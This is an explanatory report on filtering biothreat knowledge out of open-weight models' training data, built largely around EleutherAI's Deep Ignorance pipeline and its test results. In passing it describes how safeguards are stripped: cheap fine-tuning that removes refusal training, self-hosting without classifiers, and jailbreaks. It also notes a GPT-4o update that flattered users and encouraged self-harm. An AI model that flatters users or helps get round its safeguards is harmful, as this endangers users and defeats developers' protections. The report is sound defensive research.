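# Filtered Training Data and Tamper-Resistant Safeguards as Public Goods for Open-Weight AI Developers

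## Why do downloadable models need safeguards that deployment-time filters cannot give?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a typical language model, that determine how the model responds to input. Well-known examples of open-weight models are DeepSeek's R1, the GLM models of the Chinese company Z.ai and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and the public uses it through an app or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

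*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that most releases of open-weight models include neither the training data nor the training pipeline. The common label "open source" is therefore usually too generous. The framework, which Z.ai wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, also describes the benefits of openness. An organisation with sensitive records can run an open model on its own premises, researchers can study the model's internals, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it to their needs. These benefits are possible because the developer cannot control what happens to a copy, which also makes open models hard to safeguard.

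### From training data to weights

Developers make a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a training program feeds the model a very large body of text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually does. After many billions of adjustments, the weights encode grammar, facts and considerable skill.

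Annealing, also called midtraining, is a shorter late stage of pretraining on higher-quality and specialised text. *Deep Ignorance*, a study of data filtering by the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and its partners, trained each of its 6.9-billion-weight models on 500 billion tokens in ordinary pretraining and then 50 billion in annealing.

Fine-tuning comes afterwards and adjusts the weights in much the same way, using a far smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and to teach the assistant to decline certain requests. Anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune the model.

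*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Fine-tuning can add knowledge, but a small amount of fine-tuning mainly changes how the model uses what it already knows.

### A release has no undo

Releasing a model's weights means posting the files where others can download them, usually on a platform such as Hugging Face. Every download is a complete working copy. The developer can take the original down later, but the copies remain, and anyone who has one can share it.

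Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. After outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have forced them to.

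A developer's control therefore ends on the day of release, and some developers now act on this. In August 2026 Z.ai judged its new GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai first had vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access through an API, and released the weights last. Staging a release this way gives a developer time to find problems beforehand, but it doesn't help with problems discovered after the weights are out.

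### Where a safeguard can sit

A developer who wants to keep a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon can put a safeguard outside the model, inside it, or in its training data.

Deployment-time filters are classifiers or rules outside the model that screen what users ask and what the model answers. An input classifier first blocks a user's message or lets it through. The model then drafts an answer, and an output classifier checks the draft before the user sees it. The classifiers are separate programs with their own weights, and the model works without them.

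Post-training safeguards are changes made to a model after pretraining that make it refuse certain requests or appear to lack certain knowledge. The most common is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of dangerous requests paired with polite refusals until it declines similar requests by itself.

A recent test of a closed model shows that deployment-time filters can hide weak safeguards in the model itself. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several variants of the model supplied by OpenAI, some with the external classifiers switched off. Every variant with full production safeguards refused a set of requests about evading biosecurity screening, but an early variant without the classifiers rarely did. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that test. If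 GPT-6.2 Astra had been an open-weight model, the variant without classifiers would have been the one that mattered, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without them.

A data filter finds and removes chosen material from the training data before a model is trained on it. The dataset that remains is called a filtered corpus. Filtering is meant to produce a model that lacks dangerous knowledge, rather than one that has it but does not reveal it.

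### What happens on a private copy

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on a rented server with ordinary, freely available software that feeds in prompts and prints the results. No input classifier screens those prompts unless that person runs one. The developer may publish an excellent classifier with the model, and it may even be on by default, but the person controls the server and can leave the classifier out. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) added a similar caution to its tests of how well the open model GLM-5.2 withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. CAISI noted that people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust those safeguards are.

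Refusal training is part of the downloaded weights, so removing it takes some work, but not much. Refusals come from fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning can remove them. The dangerous knowledge has been in the weights since pretraining and doesn't have to be taught again, which is why so few examples are needed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten examples, costing less than $0.20 in total, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. Researchers have tried to make such training harder to remove, but *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites studies that reversed even these stronger techniques with fewer than 100 examples. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, as in work cited by Tse and colleagues where the datasets were harmless and widely used.

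*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to strip a model's safeguards, and identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the concern. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who do not modify weights, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of the original developer. However, a professional team can strip a model once and post the result, which ordinary users can then download and run. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards already exist.

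Defenders of open models argue that fine-tuning can also remove a closed model's refusal training, and this seems right. *The Open-Weight Paradox* observes that the ten-example attack worked on the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as the open Llama-2, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service. Any company that lets customers fine-tune its models has the same weakness, so restricting open weights leaves much of the problem in place. But the closed company keeps defenses that the open developer has given up. It can inspect the fine-tuning data (though reliably catching disguised data is still an unsolved problem), close the customer's account, and keep its classifiers running in front of the altered model. It can also respond to jailbreaks. When Far.ai, a nonprofit, tested two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, it turned up hundreds of jailbreaks that work on almost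 any request, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that a closed laboratory can patch a model after such a discovery.

If data filtering keeps a model from learning something, a downloader cannot recover it just by retraining the model's behavior. The downloader has to supply the missing knowledge by finding suitable text, preparing it and training on enough of it. A model's tamper resistance is how much effort, data and compute this takes. No known safeguard has unlimited tamper resistance, and Casper and colleagues note that someone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts stringent filtering among the most promising safeguards for open models because undoing it often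 takes far more compute than undoing a post-training safeguard. It also reports that filtering does not necessarily withstand fine-tuning in protein models.

Filtering the training data does not stop in-context retrieval. If a user pastes a scientific paper into the prompt or connects the model to a search tool, the model can use that information even if it never learned the subject in training.

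### When someone else runs the model

Deployment-time filters have a large role in open-weight models because many people use these models through a host and never download them. The host may be the developer's own website, a cloud company that rents out access, or a small firm that has built an app on the model. The host controls the machine, so it can put classifiers in front of the model, as a closed developer would. Z.ai, for example, can do this for its hosted GLM service.

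Model size also pushes people towards hosts. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models need substantial compute and expertise to run or fine-tune, which for now concentrates the risk of private misuse at the frontier among well-resourced actors. This protection is temporary because models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

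A small host does not need to build its own classifier, because several organisations give theirs away. Since 2023, Meta has published the Llama Guard series, which labels both prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the host writes a policy setting out what it forbids, and the classifier assesses whether content breaks that policy and returns its conclusion and reasoning. OpenAI says developers decide how to use these conclusions, if they use them at all. The classifier comes in two sizes under a licence that permits commercial use and modification.

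The technical report gives the larger version F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms, of 82.9% and 79.3% on two public tests of content moderation. The smaller version scored 82.9% and 79.9%, so a host could choose the cheaper model without losing performance on these tests. OpenAI notes that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that reasoning through a policy for every message can take a lot of time and compute.

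OpenAI developed the classifier gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), an initiative that builds and maintains free safety software. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes the classifier as a core component of OpenAI's own safety systems that is now open to everyone. For 2026, ROOST planned to spread common building blocks so that organisations would stop duplicating one another's safety work. Its collection gained more open classifiers that year, including PolicyLM, a small one from the company Musubi. The French developer Mistral released another open classifier, Shieldstral, that summer.

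Developers already share safeguards for use at deployment, but two things limit their value for biosecurity. First, the ready-made policies that accompany OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) deal with teenagers, so a small host that wanted to screen for dangerous biology would need someone able to write that policy and judge borderline cases. Second, a shared classifier protects only the services whose operators choose to run it, and a determined person with the weights can run a private copy without it. Such tools are still worth having, and Tse and colleagues recommend them on the grounds that they prevent accidental misuse, put off unsophisticated actors and give other developers a starting point.

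### Why biology, and how far behind open models are

Biology attracts this attention because so much of its knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, methods for making vaccines can also be used to engineer dangerous viruses (SecureBio, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*). The fear is that a capable model could give a malicious person patient, expert guidance through work that used to require years of training or a willing specialist.

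BioTIER is a set of 542 prompts written by specialists. Models should refuse 398 of them, at least when the user is an ordinary member of the public, and answer the other 144. SecureBio ran it on 52 models from ten developers. The most cautious models, all closed, refused nearly all the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. Both evaluations tested models as their developers released them. An hour of hostile fine-tuning would presumably lower the refusal rate of any open model that still refuses some requests.

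Weak refusals in open models matter because these models are not far behind closed ones in capability. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many tests. That gap is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI's measurements suggest a slightly longer lag, as it rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. These figures don't measure biology in particular, but SaferAI tested biology and placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading closed models. After a closed model first shows a worrying ability, developers of open models thus have perhaps half a year before open models can be expected to show it too.

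How much danger this poses is disputed. In a 2025 laboratory trial by the organisation Active Site, access to language models did not improve novices' performance. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found an explanation in the participants' transcripts, which show that the models frequently gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 give better advice on the same points. A new trial might still find no improvement, but the 2025 result is now weaker evidence that chatbots cannot make up for a novice's lack of hands-on skill.

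Nearly all the evidence consists of test scores, and *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) addresses the gap between such scores and an estimate of real-world risk. Someone who wants to do harm also needs materials, equipment, time and luck, which a quiz doesn't measure. People also disagree about what an open model should be compared with. If it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere, it adds little risk, however alarming its answers look in isolation. Even if the risk is small, a cheap safeguard may be worth having, but one that is expensive or makes the model less useful to honest biologists needs a stronger case.

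### Safeguards as public goods

Economists call something a public good if one party's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be excluded. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for the tenth passer-by as well as for the first, and the people who paid for it have no practical way to keep its light from those who did not. Everyone would like somebody else to pay for public goods, so there tend to be too few of them unless a government, a charity or an unusually generous firm pays.

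A data filter, a filtered corpus or a written account of what worked becomes a public good once somebody publishes it. A thousand developers can use the same filter without using it up. As is usual with public goods, too few are produced. EleutherAI observes that academic and nonprofit groups have rarely studied pretraining in public because of the cost, while companies with the money have competitive and legal reasons to keep their methods secret. When its study appeared in 2025, some developers, including OpenAI, had reported filtering their data for safety, but none had described how they did it, how much they removed or what difference it made.

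That shortage hurts small developers most. These are companies, nonprofits and academic groups that release open-weight models without a frontier laboratory's budget or biosecurity staff. They increasingly face biosecurity expectations in the form of legal duties, voluntary standards, or demands from funders, customers and hosts. A large firm can hire virologists to decide which documents are dangerous and engineers to test whether the finished model resists tampering, but a four-person university laboratory cannot. If every developer has to do this work alone, the expectations will favour firms that already have large safety teams.

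Under the proposal, a few well-equipped groups would therefore build the filters, test them and publish the results, and small developers would use them instead of employing their own biosecurity experts. A group that pretrains its own model can apply a published filter or start from a filtered corpus. Many small developers only fine-tune models that others have released, and by then it is too late to filter, because the dangerous knowledge is already in the weights. They need a base model that someone has pretrained on a filtered corpus and released. In both cases, the protection is limited by how well the filter can pick out dangerous text from hundreds of millions of documents, nearly all of them harmless.

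## How does a filter find and remove biothreat text from training data?

The most detailed public account of such a filter is *Deep Ignorance*, which EleutherAI wrote with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It came out in August 2025, and ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, published it in 2026. Kyle O'Brien led the filtering work. The team trained models that differed only in their training data, some on the full corpus and others on filtered versions, so that it could attribute any difference in their knowledge to the filter.

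The filter targets biothreat proxy knowledge, which is comparatively harmless biology that researchers measure in place of dangerous knowledge. Using a proxy let the team be fairly open about its data and results. The team measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by subject experts. Its creators had also collected 24,453 scientific papers containing proxy knowledge, including the papers behind the questions, and 66,360 papers on general biology. The team could use these two collections to work out how to tell proxy knowledge from biology the filter should keep.

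EleutherAI filtered 409,935,485 pretraining documents from the English-language web and about 89 million annealing documents, many of them academic papers. Nobody could read that many documents, and running a large language model over all of them would cost too much. EleutherAI therefore ran a quick word search on everything and a slower classifier on the documents that the search flagged.

### The blocklist

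The word search uses a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms. To make it, the team gave 15,231 of the proxy papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and asked it to extract technical terms that rarely occur outside scientific writing. They told it to leave out words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common. The same model then judged whether each term, on its own, related to biological risk.

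The team then compared how often each term occurred in the proxy papers and in the general biology papers. It kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the proxy papers. The team chose this cut-off by trying several values on documents it had set aside. This check kept the list from filling up with words that any biologist uses.

A program searches every document for these terms. If it finds fewer than two, the document stays in the corpus with no further review, as 91.58% of the pretraining documents and 90.64% of the annealing documents did. If it finds two or more, it flags the document. A strict filter removes every flagged document, while a more selective one sends them to the classifier.

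EleutherAI uses three short texts to illustrate the careful version of the filter, in which a classifier scores any text that matches a blocklist. A sentence about a French philosopher doesn't match the blocklist, so it stays. A reminder to cover your cough matches, but the classifier gives it a low score, so it stays too. A text on how to make a dangerous microbe matches and gets a high score, so the pipeline removes it.

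### The classifier and its labels

The classifier is a version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model designed for analysing text rather than writing it. The team fine-tuned it to estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that a document contains proxy knowledge. The pipeline removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. ModernBERT can process only 8,192 tokens at a time, so the team split longer documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk exceeded the threshold. Because the classifier is small and processes only suspect documents, the whole pipeline used less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

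A classifier learns from labelled examples. The expert-chosen papers were the obvious place to start, but nearly all of them are scientific. The same knowledge can appear on the web in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions, and a classifier trained only on scientific papers may fail to recognise it there.

To widen the sample, the team had a Llama model rewrite every proxy paper as an article, a lecture and an exam, keeping the technical content. It did the same for some of the general biology papers, because otherwise the classifier might have learned to flag lectures and exams for their format alone. The team also kept every rewrite in the same batch as its original, so that it never tested the classifier on a rewrite of a paper from the training set.

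It added harmless examples from other fields, such as law, physics and economics. It also labeled texts on hacking as harmless, because the classifier was meant to detect only biology. A developer who also wanted to remove dangerous cybersecurity knowledge would need another classifier, or at least different labels.

Finally, the team had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 real web pages that the blocklist had flagged, using written criteria. They instructed the model to label a page as proxy knowledge if it met any one criterion or was borderline, and to lean toward that label for technical text about COVID-19.

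The finished training set had 198,184 documents, of which 67,517 were examples of proxy knowledge, the text to be removed. These examples were 15,231 original papers, 45,801 rewrites and 6,485 web pages. Experts had chosen fewer than a quarter of the examples, and a language model had written or labelled the rest.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that the real web pages were worth the effort. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One was a search for listed names. Another used a "canary" model trained on harmful text. If the canary predicts a document's words much better than an ordinary model does, the document is probably harmful too. The experiment also included a small fine-tuned classifier and a much larger model, Claude 3.5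 Sonnet, which was given a written definition of harm.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they tested these methods on documents written by Claude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and the small classifier scored 0.94. On real pretraining data, filtering with the small classifier alone reduced a model's harmful knowledge, but when the researchers added Claude as a second check, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the test of harmful knowledge than a model trained with no filter. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the invented ones, and that a classifier can learn a subtle idea of harm more easily from labelled examples than from a definition. A developer who borrows a filter would be wise to check it on a few hundred pages from their own corpus, even if it scored well elsewhere.

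### Misses and false alarms

Researchers describe a filter's mistakes with two numbers. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter finds. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. Suppose a collection contains 100 hazardous documents, and a filter flags 200 documents, 98 of which are hazardous. Its recall is 98% and its precision is 49%.

The blocklist's figures are close to this example. EleutherAI measured 98.0% recall and 58.3% precision on a test set of papers and rewrites. When the team added the web pages that Llama had labelled, recall was 98.2% and precision fell to 44.0%.

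Neither precision figure is a good estimate for the web as a whole. Precision depends on how common hazardous documents are, and they made up more than a third of both test sets. They are rare on the web, so a larger share of the documents flagged there will be false positives.

The labelled web pages give a better estimate of how many flagged documents are false alarms. The blocklist had flagged all of the roughly 75,000 pages, and Llama labelled about 8,500 of them (11%) as containing proxy knowledge. If those pages are typical, about nine in ten web documents that the blocklist flags are false alarms, even though Llama was told to count borderline cases as hazardous.

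Recall is harder to estimate for web pages, and the 98% figure in effect describes scientific papers and their rewrites. Llama labelled only web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so a hazardous page that used none of the listed terms could not be counted as a miss.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which favours confining dangerous knowledge to particular weights that a developer can then remove, cites the 44% precision as evidence that good labels are the critical challenge for filtering. This is a fair criticism of the blocklist, and if anything the figure overstates how well the blocklist works. But the blocklist is only half of the pipeline, and the classifier is meant to clear its false alarms.

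EleutherAI reports no precision or recall for the classifier, and did not measure the accuracy of either filtering stage on the real corpus because labelling enough documents would have been too much work. It infers that recall is high because the finished models scored close to random guessing on WMDP-Bio. Those scores are good evidence about the knowledge WMDP-Bio tests, but weaker evidence about other hazardous biology, because the blocklist and the test questions draw on the same collection of papers.

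EleutherAI looked at a sample of the text it had removed. Most of it came from academic papers and web pages, and much of the academic material was ordinary biomedicine, including a review of whether infections play a role in Crohn's disease. Many of the obvious errors involved text that mentioned the pandemic. For instance, both stages flagged a news report about oil prices during the Omicron wave and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament canceled because of COVID-19. EleutherAI concludes that its filters probably have high false-positive rates and that engineers could build a more precise one.

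### How much to remove

The threshold determines how many of the suspects the classifier lets back in. EleutherAI trained models with several combinations, three of which show the range:

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8.42% (blocklist only) | 9.36% (blocklist only) |
| Weak | 8.42% (blocklist only) | 4.96% (blocklist, then classifier with threshold 0.0105) |
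| Extra weak | 0.94% (blocklist, then classifier with threshold 0.5) | 2.02% (blocklist, then classifier with threshold 0.5) |

The name "weak" is a little misleading, because the weak filter is as strict as the strong one on pretraining data. The two differ only in annealing, where the weak filter's classifier keeps almost half of the flagged documents.

The strong filter removes 8.42% of the 409,935,485 pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. The extra-weak filter removes 0.94%, or about 3.9 million. The difference, about 30.7 million documents, depends on whether the developer uses the classifier and where they set the threshold.

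Llama's labels suggest that 11% of the 34.5 million suspect documents, or about 3.9 million, contain proxy knowledge. The extra-weak filter removes almost exactly that number, probably because the classifier learned partly from Llama's labels and a threshold of 0.5 should roughly reproduce them. The filter will still keep some hazardous documents that score below 0.5 and remove some harmless ones that score above it.

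Lowering the threshold removes more of the hazardous documents but also more of the harmless ones. At a threshold of 0.0105, the pipeline removes any document with a chunk that the classifier rates as more than about 1% likely to contain proxy knowledge, so it can remove harmless documents such as one about a basketball tournament.

A threshold only makes sense with the classifier it was chosen for, because two classifiers can give very different scores to the same document. Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.939 is therefore not necessarily more lenient than 0.0105, even though it is much higher. A developer who adopts a published classifier should also adopt its threshold or find a new one by testing.

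EleutherAI deliberately removed too much, because a model may learn something the developer wanted to keep out from a hazardous document the filter misses, while a harmless document lost from among hundreds of millions usually has others like it. Removing nearly a tenth of the data did little harm to scores on most general tests, less than the team had expected. EleutherAI came to think that filtering too little is a more common danger than filtering too much.

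Rathi and Radford (2026) found similar results in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where they tried to keep medical knowledge out of small models. To test how much labeling errors matter, they randomly flipped some of their best classifier's labels and trained models on data filtered with the altered labels. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made the filter much less effective.

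Their remedy was to lower the threshold and remove far more text. An aggressive filter removes nearly all of the target material but leaves some related harmless material, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subject from what is left. But this works better with more training compute, and the most aggressive filters made the models worse overall. A small developer training a small model is less able to compensate for a crude filter this way.

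If a filter removes a lot of biology and the developer replaces it with general web text, the model trains on less science overall. For the weak filter, EleutherAI replaced the documents it removed from the annealing data with suspect documents that the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. It also trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass through their data, so that every model received the same amount of text.

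### Choices for another developer

Before filtering, a developer has to decide what counts as hazardous. EleutherAI set this problem aside by targeting whatever WMDP-Bio tests. It acknowledges that a real release would need a precise boundary, and that drawing one usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit. Anyone who reuses the filter also adopts the judgments behind WMDP-Bio about which biology is hazardous.

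Some biological information is too dangerous for the general public but useful to specialists. SecureBio's BioTIER test has a category for prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the public but answer for verified researchers. A data filter cannot separate these two groups, because it removes or keeps each document for all of a model's users. Rathi and Radford suggest that a closed developer could offer a filtered model to the public and a full one to trusted users. A developer of open-weight models could do this only by keeping the full version off the internet.

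Rathi and Radford point out that some text may improve a model's ability in a hazardous subject without obviously discussing it. A classifier trained to recognise the subject will let such text through.

Another choice is whether to remove whole documents or only parts of them. EleutherAI's pipeline removes whole documents, so it can discard an entire textbook because of one suspicious chunk. Keeping a mostly harmless textbook would also be risky, since models can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English web pages. They filter individual tokens, which keeps more of the harmless text but requires a classifier that uses the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" may refer to biology or to computer security. The labels used to train the classifier need not be very fine,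 since it did almost as well when each token inherited the label of its sentence or document.

Developers of multilingual models have more work to do. EleutherAI used English text both for pretraining and to train the classifier. It suspects that this is why the pipeline removed harmless translation exercises, including one in French and English that mentions drought monitoring. In other languages, missing biothreat text is probably a bigger problem than removing harmless text. Many scientific names are the same across European languages, so the blocklist would presumably catch some French or Spanish papers, but it would be little use on Chinese or Arabic text. Machine-translating the labelled papers might help as the rewrites did, though EleutherAI did not try it.

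The filter also works less well on code. EleutherAI's annealing data included questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a group of websites popular with programmers, and most of the documents the pipeline removed from this source seem to have been false alarms. In one, a programmer asks how to protect compiled software from reverse engineering. The blocklist and the classifier also disagreed far more often on Stack Exchange than on papers or web pages. A developer with a lot of code in the corpus should therefore not use the blocklist by itself, and would benefit from adding labelled examples of code to the classifier's training set.

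Many developers now also train on synthetic text, meaning text written by another language model. If that model learned from unfiltered data, its output can reintroduce the knowledge that the filter removed. EleutherAI's annealing data included a small set of machine-written science questions and answers. Most of the documents removed from this set that the team examined did contain biology close to the target.

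Even false biology can be a problem. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the proxy papers so that their advanced biology was wrong, then mixed the results into the annealing data of filtered models. EleutherAI hoped that a model with false beliefs would be harder to retrain than an ignorant one, but the models' scores on proxy knowledge often went up. It suspects that the documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better on its tests, and that documents rewritten one by one did not teach a consistent set of false beliefs. For a developer who uses synthetic text, it makes sense to generate all of it first and then filter the complete mix.

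## Does filtering keep the knowledge out, and what else does the model lose?

A filter may work well enough even if it discards a lot of harmless text and misses some hazardous text. Developers can check by testing models trained on the remaining text. EleutherAI had to fix the test before it could compare its 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on filtered and unfiltered data.

### A test that models could pass by guessing

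WMDP-Bio offers four answers to each question, so random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. When the team showed three larger open-weight models the answers without the questions, they picked the right one 50% to 55% of the time. A model can evidently score well above chance on WMDP-Bio by noticing which answer sounds right, and filtering out biology data won't remove that skill.

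EleutherAI therefore made two stricter versions. For the first, it dropped the 405 questions (31.8% of the total) that all three models had answered correctly without reading them. It calls the remaining 868 questions robust.

The second is a fill-in version, in which the model never sees the answers side by side. A program takes each answer separately and calculates how probable the model makes it as a continuation of the question. It averages over the answer's n tokens, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage:

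score = (1/n) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token n)]

The probability of each token in an answer depends on the question and the answer's earlier tokens. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This method doesn't work for questions with options like "all of the above", and dropping those left 1,076 questions.

The repair matters because the guessable questions made the filtered model seem to know more than it did. The strong filter lowered the score on the full original test from 52.8% to 39.9%, but that total includes the 405 guessable questions, on which the filtered model scored 49.1%.

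### What the filtered models still knew

The table gives scores on the two repaired tests, where lower is better, and on general tests, where higher is better. MMLU covers 57 school and professional subjects, and LAMBADA measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. The average also includes two tests of common sense.

| Filter | Robust multiple choice | Fill-in | MMLU | LAMBADA | General average |
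|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 47.1% | 56.1% |
| Strong (blocklist only) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Weak (classifier in annealing only) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 51.8% | 57.4% |

On the fill-in test, all three filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. With 1,076 questions, luck typically moves a score by about 1.3 points, so the small differences between the models' scores could easily be due to chance.

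The multiple-choice result is less clear. The unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance, and the strongly filtered one still scored 10 points above. EleutherAI suspects that some questions can still be answered through shortcuts, which is plausible because it removed only those that all three models could guess. The filtered models may also have kept some vague knowledge, enough to rule out a bad answer but too little to favor the right one unprompted. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

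The team did rule out one other explanation, that the models were bad at the multiple-choice format because filtering had removed so many biology quizzes. It fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

A bigger reservation is that the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge either. The team stopped adding training data once that model passed 50% on the original test, to save money for other experiments. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger, scores 64.6% on the robust questions and 46.3% on the fill-in test. Training on many times more text would also expose a model to many more of the hazardous documents that a filter misses.

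The paper also leaves unclear how much text the team needed to remove. The classifier kept some of the suspect documents, and models trained with those documents included still scored close to chance on the fill-in test. But the paper reports no scores for the extra-weak filter, which removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents. If that filter worked nearly as well, the team could have kept most of the biology text it removed.

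A score at chance shows that a model can't recall certain harmless facts that are closely related to dangerous ones. The model probably lacks many of the dangerous facts too, but this is an inference. A high score doesn't by itself make a model dangerous, because real misuse may also require interpreting images and using tools, as EleutherAI notes.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues' filter also targeted chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data, and drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both datasets were the same size.

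At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above chance:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

By the same formula, EleutherAI's strong filter removed about 42% of the above-chance score on the robust questions and all of it on the fill-in test. The results of the two experiments are therefore closer than they appear from the raw numbers. However, Chen and colleagues started from a model that scored less than nine points above chance, so they had little knowledge to remove, and they used the questions without repairing them.

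The tests showed no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology at that threshold, although the mathematics results were noisy. More aggressive filtering hurt chemistry and biology most. Adding a search for listed names to the classifier brought no consistent improvement. The tests did not cover whether fine-tuning could restore what the filter had removed.

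### Filtering tokens, and what happens as models grow

Neither experiment shows how filtering works at different model sizes. To find out, Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Models this small know too little about dangerous biology for a test to detect its loss, so they filtered out medicine instead and tried to preserve the rest of biology.

They compared removing whole documents with two ways of filtering individual tokens. In masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a blank marker. For the same loss of medical ability, the model lost less of its biology ability when tokens were filtered than when documents were.

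They estimated how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model, it would need about 30 times less compute to match document filtering and more than 7,000 times less to match token removal. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

These ratios can be converted to model sizes because compute grows roughly with the square of the number of weights when developers increase model size and training data together, as Rathi and Radford did. A ratio of 7,000 means that the 1.8-billion-weight model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with about 22 million weights. That is smaller than any model in the main series, so the figure probably depends on extending a trend line. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model would have about 330 million weights, so the filtered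 model keeps a fair amount of medical knowledge.

The largest models scored near chance on two medical exams. They also answered consumers' health questions badly. The token-filtered models were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model on these questions.

The pair then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model. For comparison, they also tested a model treated with RMU, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects. At 1.8 billion weights, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing masking took 3 times as many and undoing removal took 13 times as many.

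Document filtering, the kind EleutherAI uses, had only a modest advantage here, whereas EleutherAI found a more than tenfold advantage over post-training methods. The trend with model size is also less reassuring than the 7,000 figure. Whatever the safeguard, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute to recover the knowledge, though RMU weakened faster than filtering.

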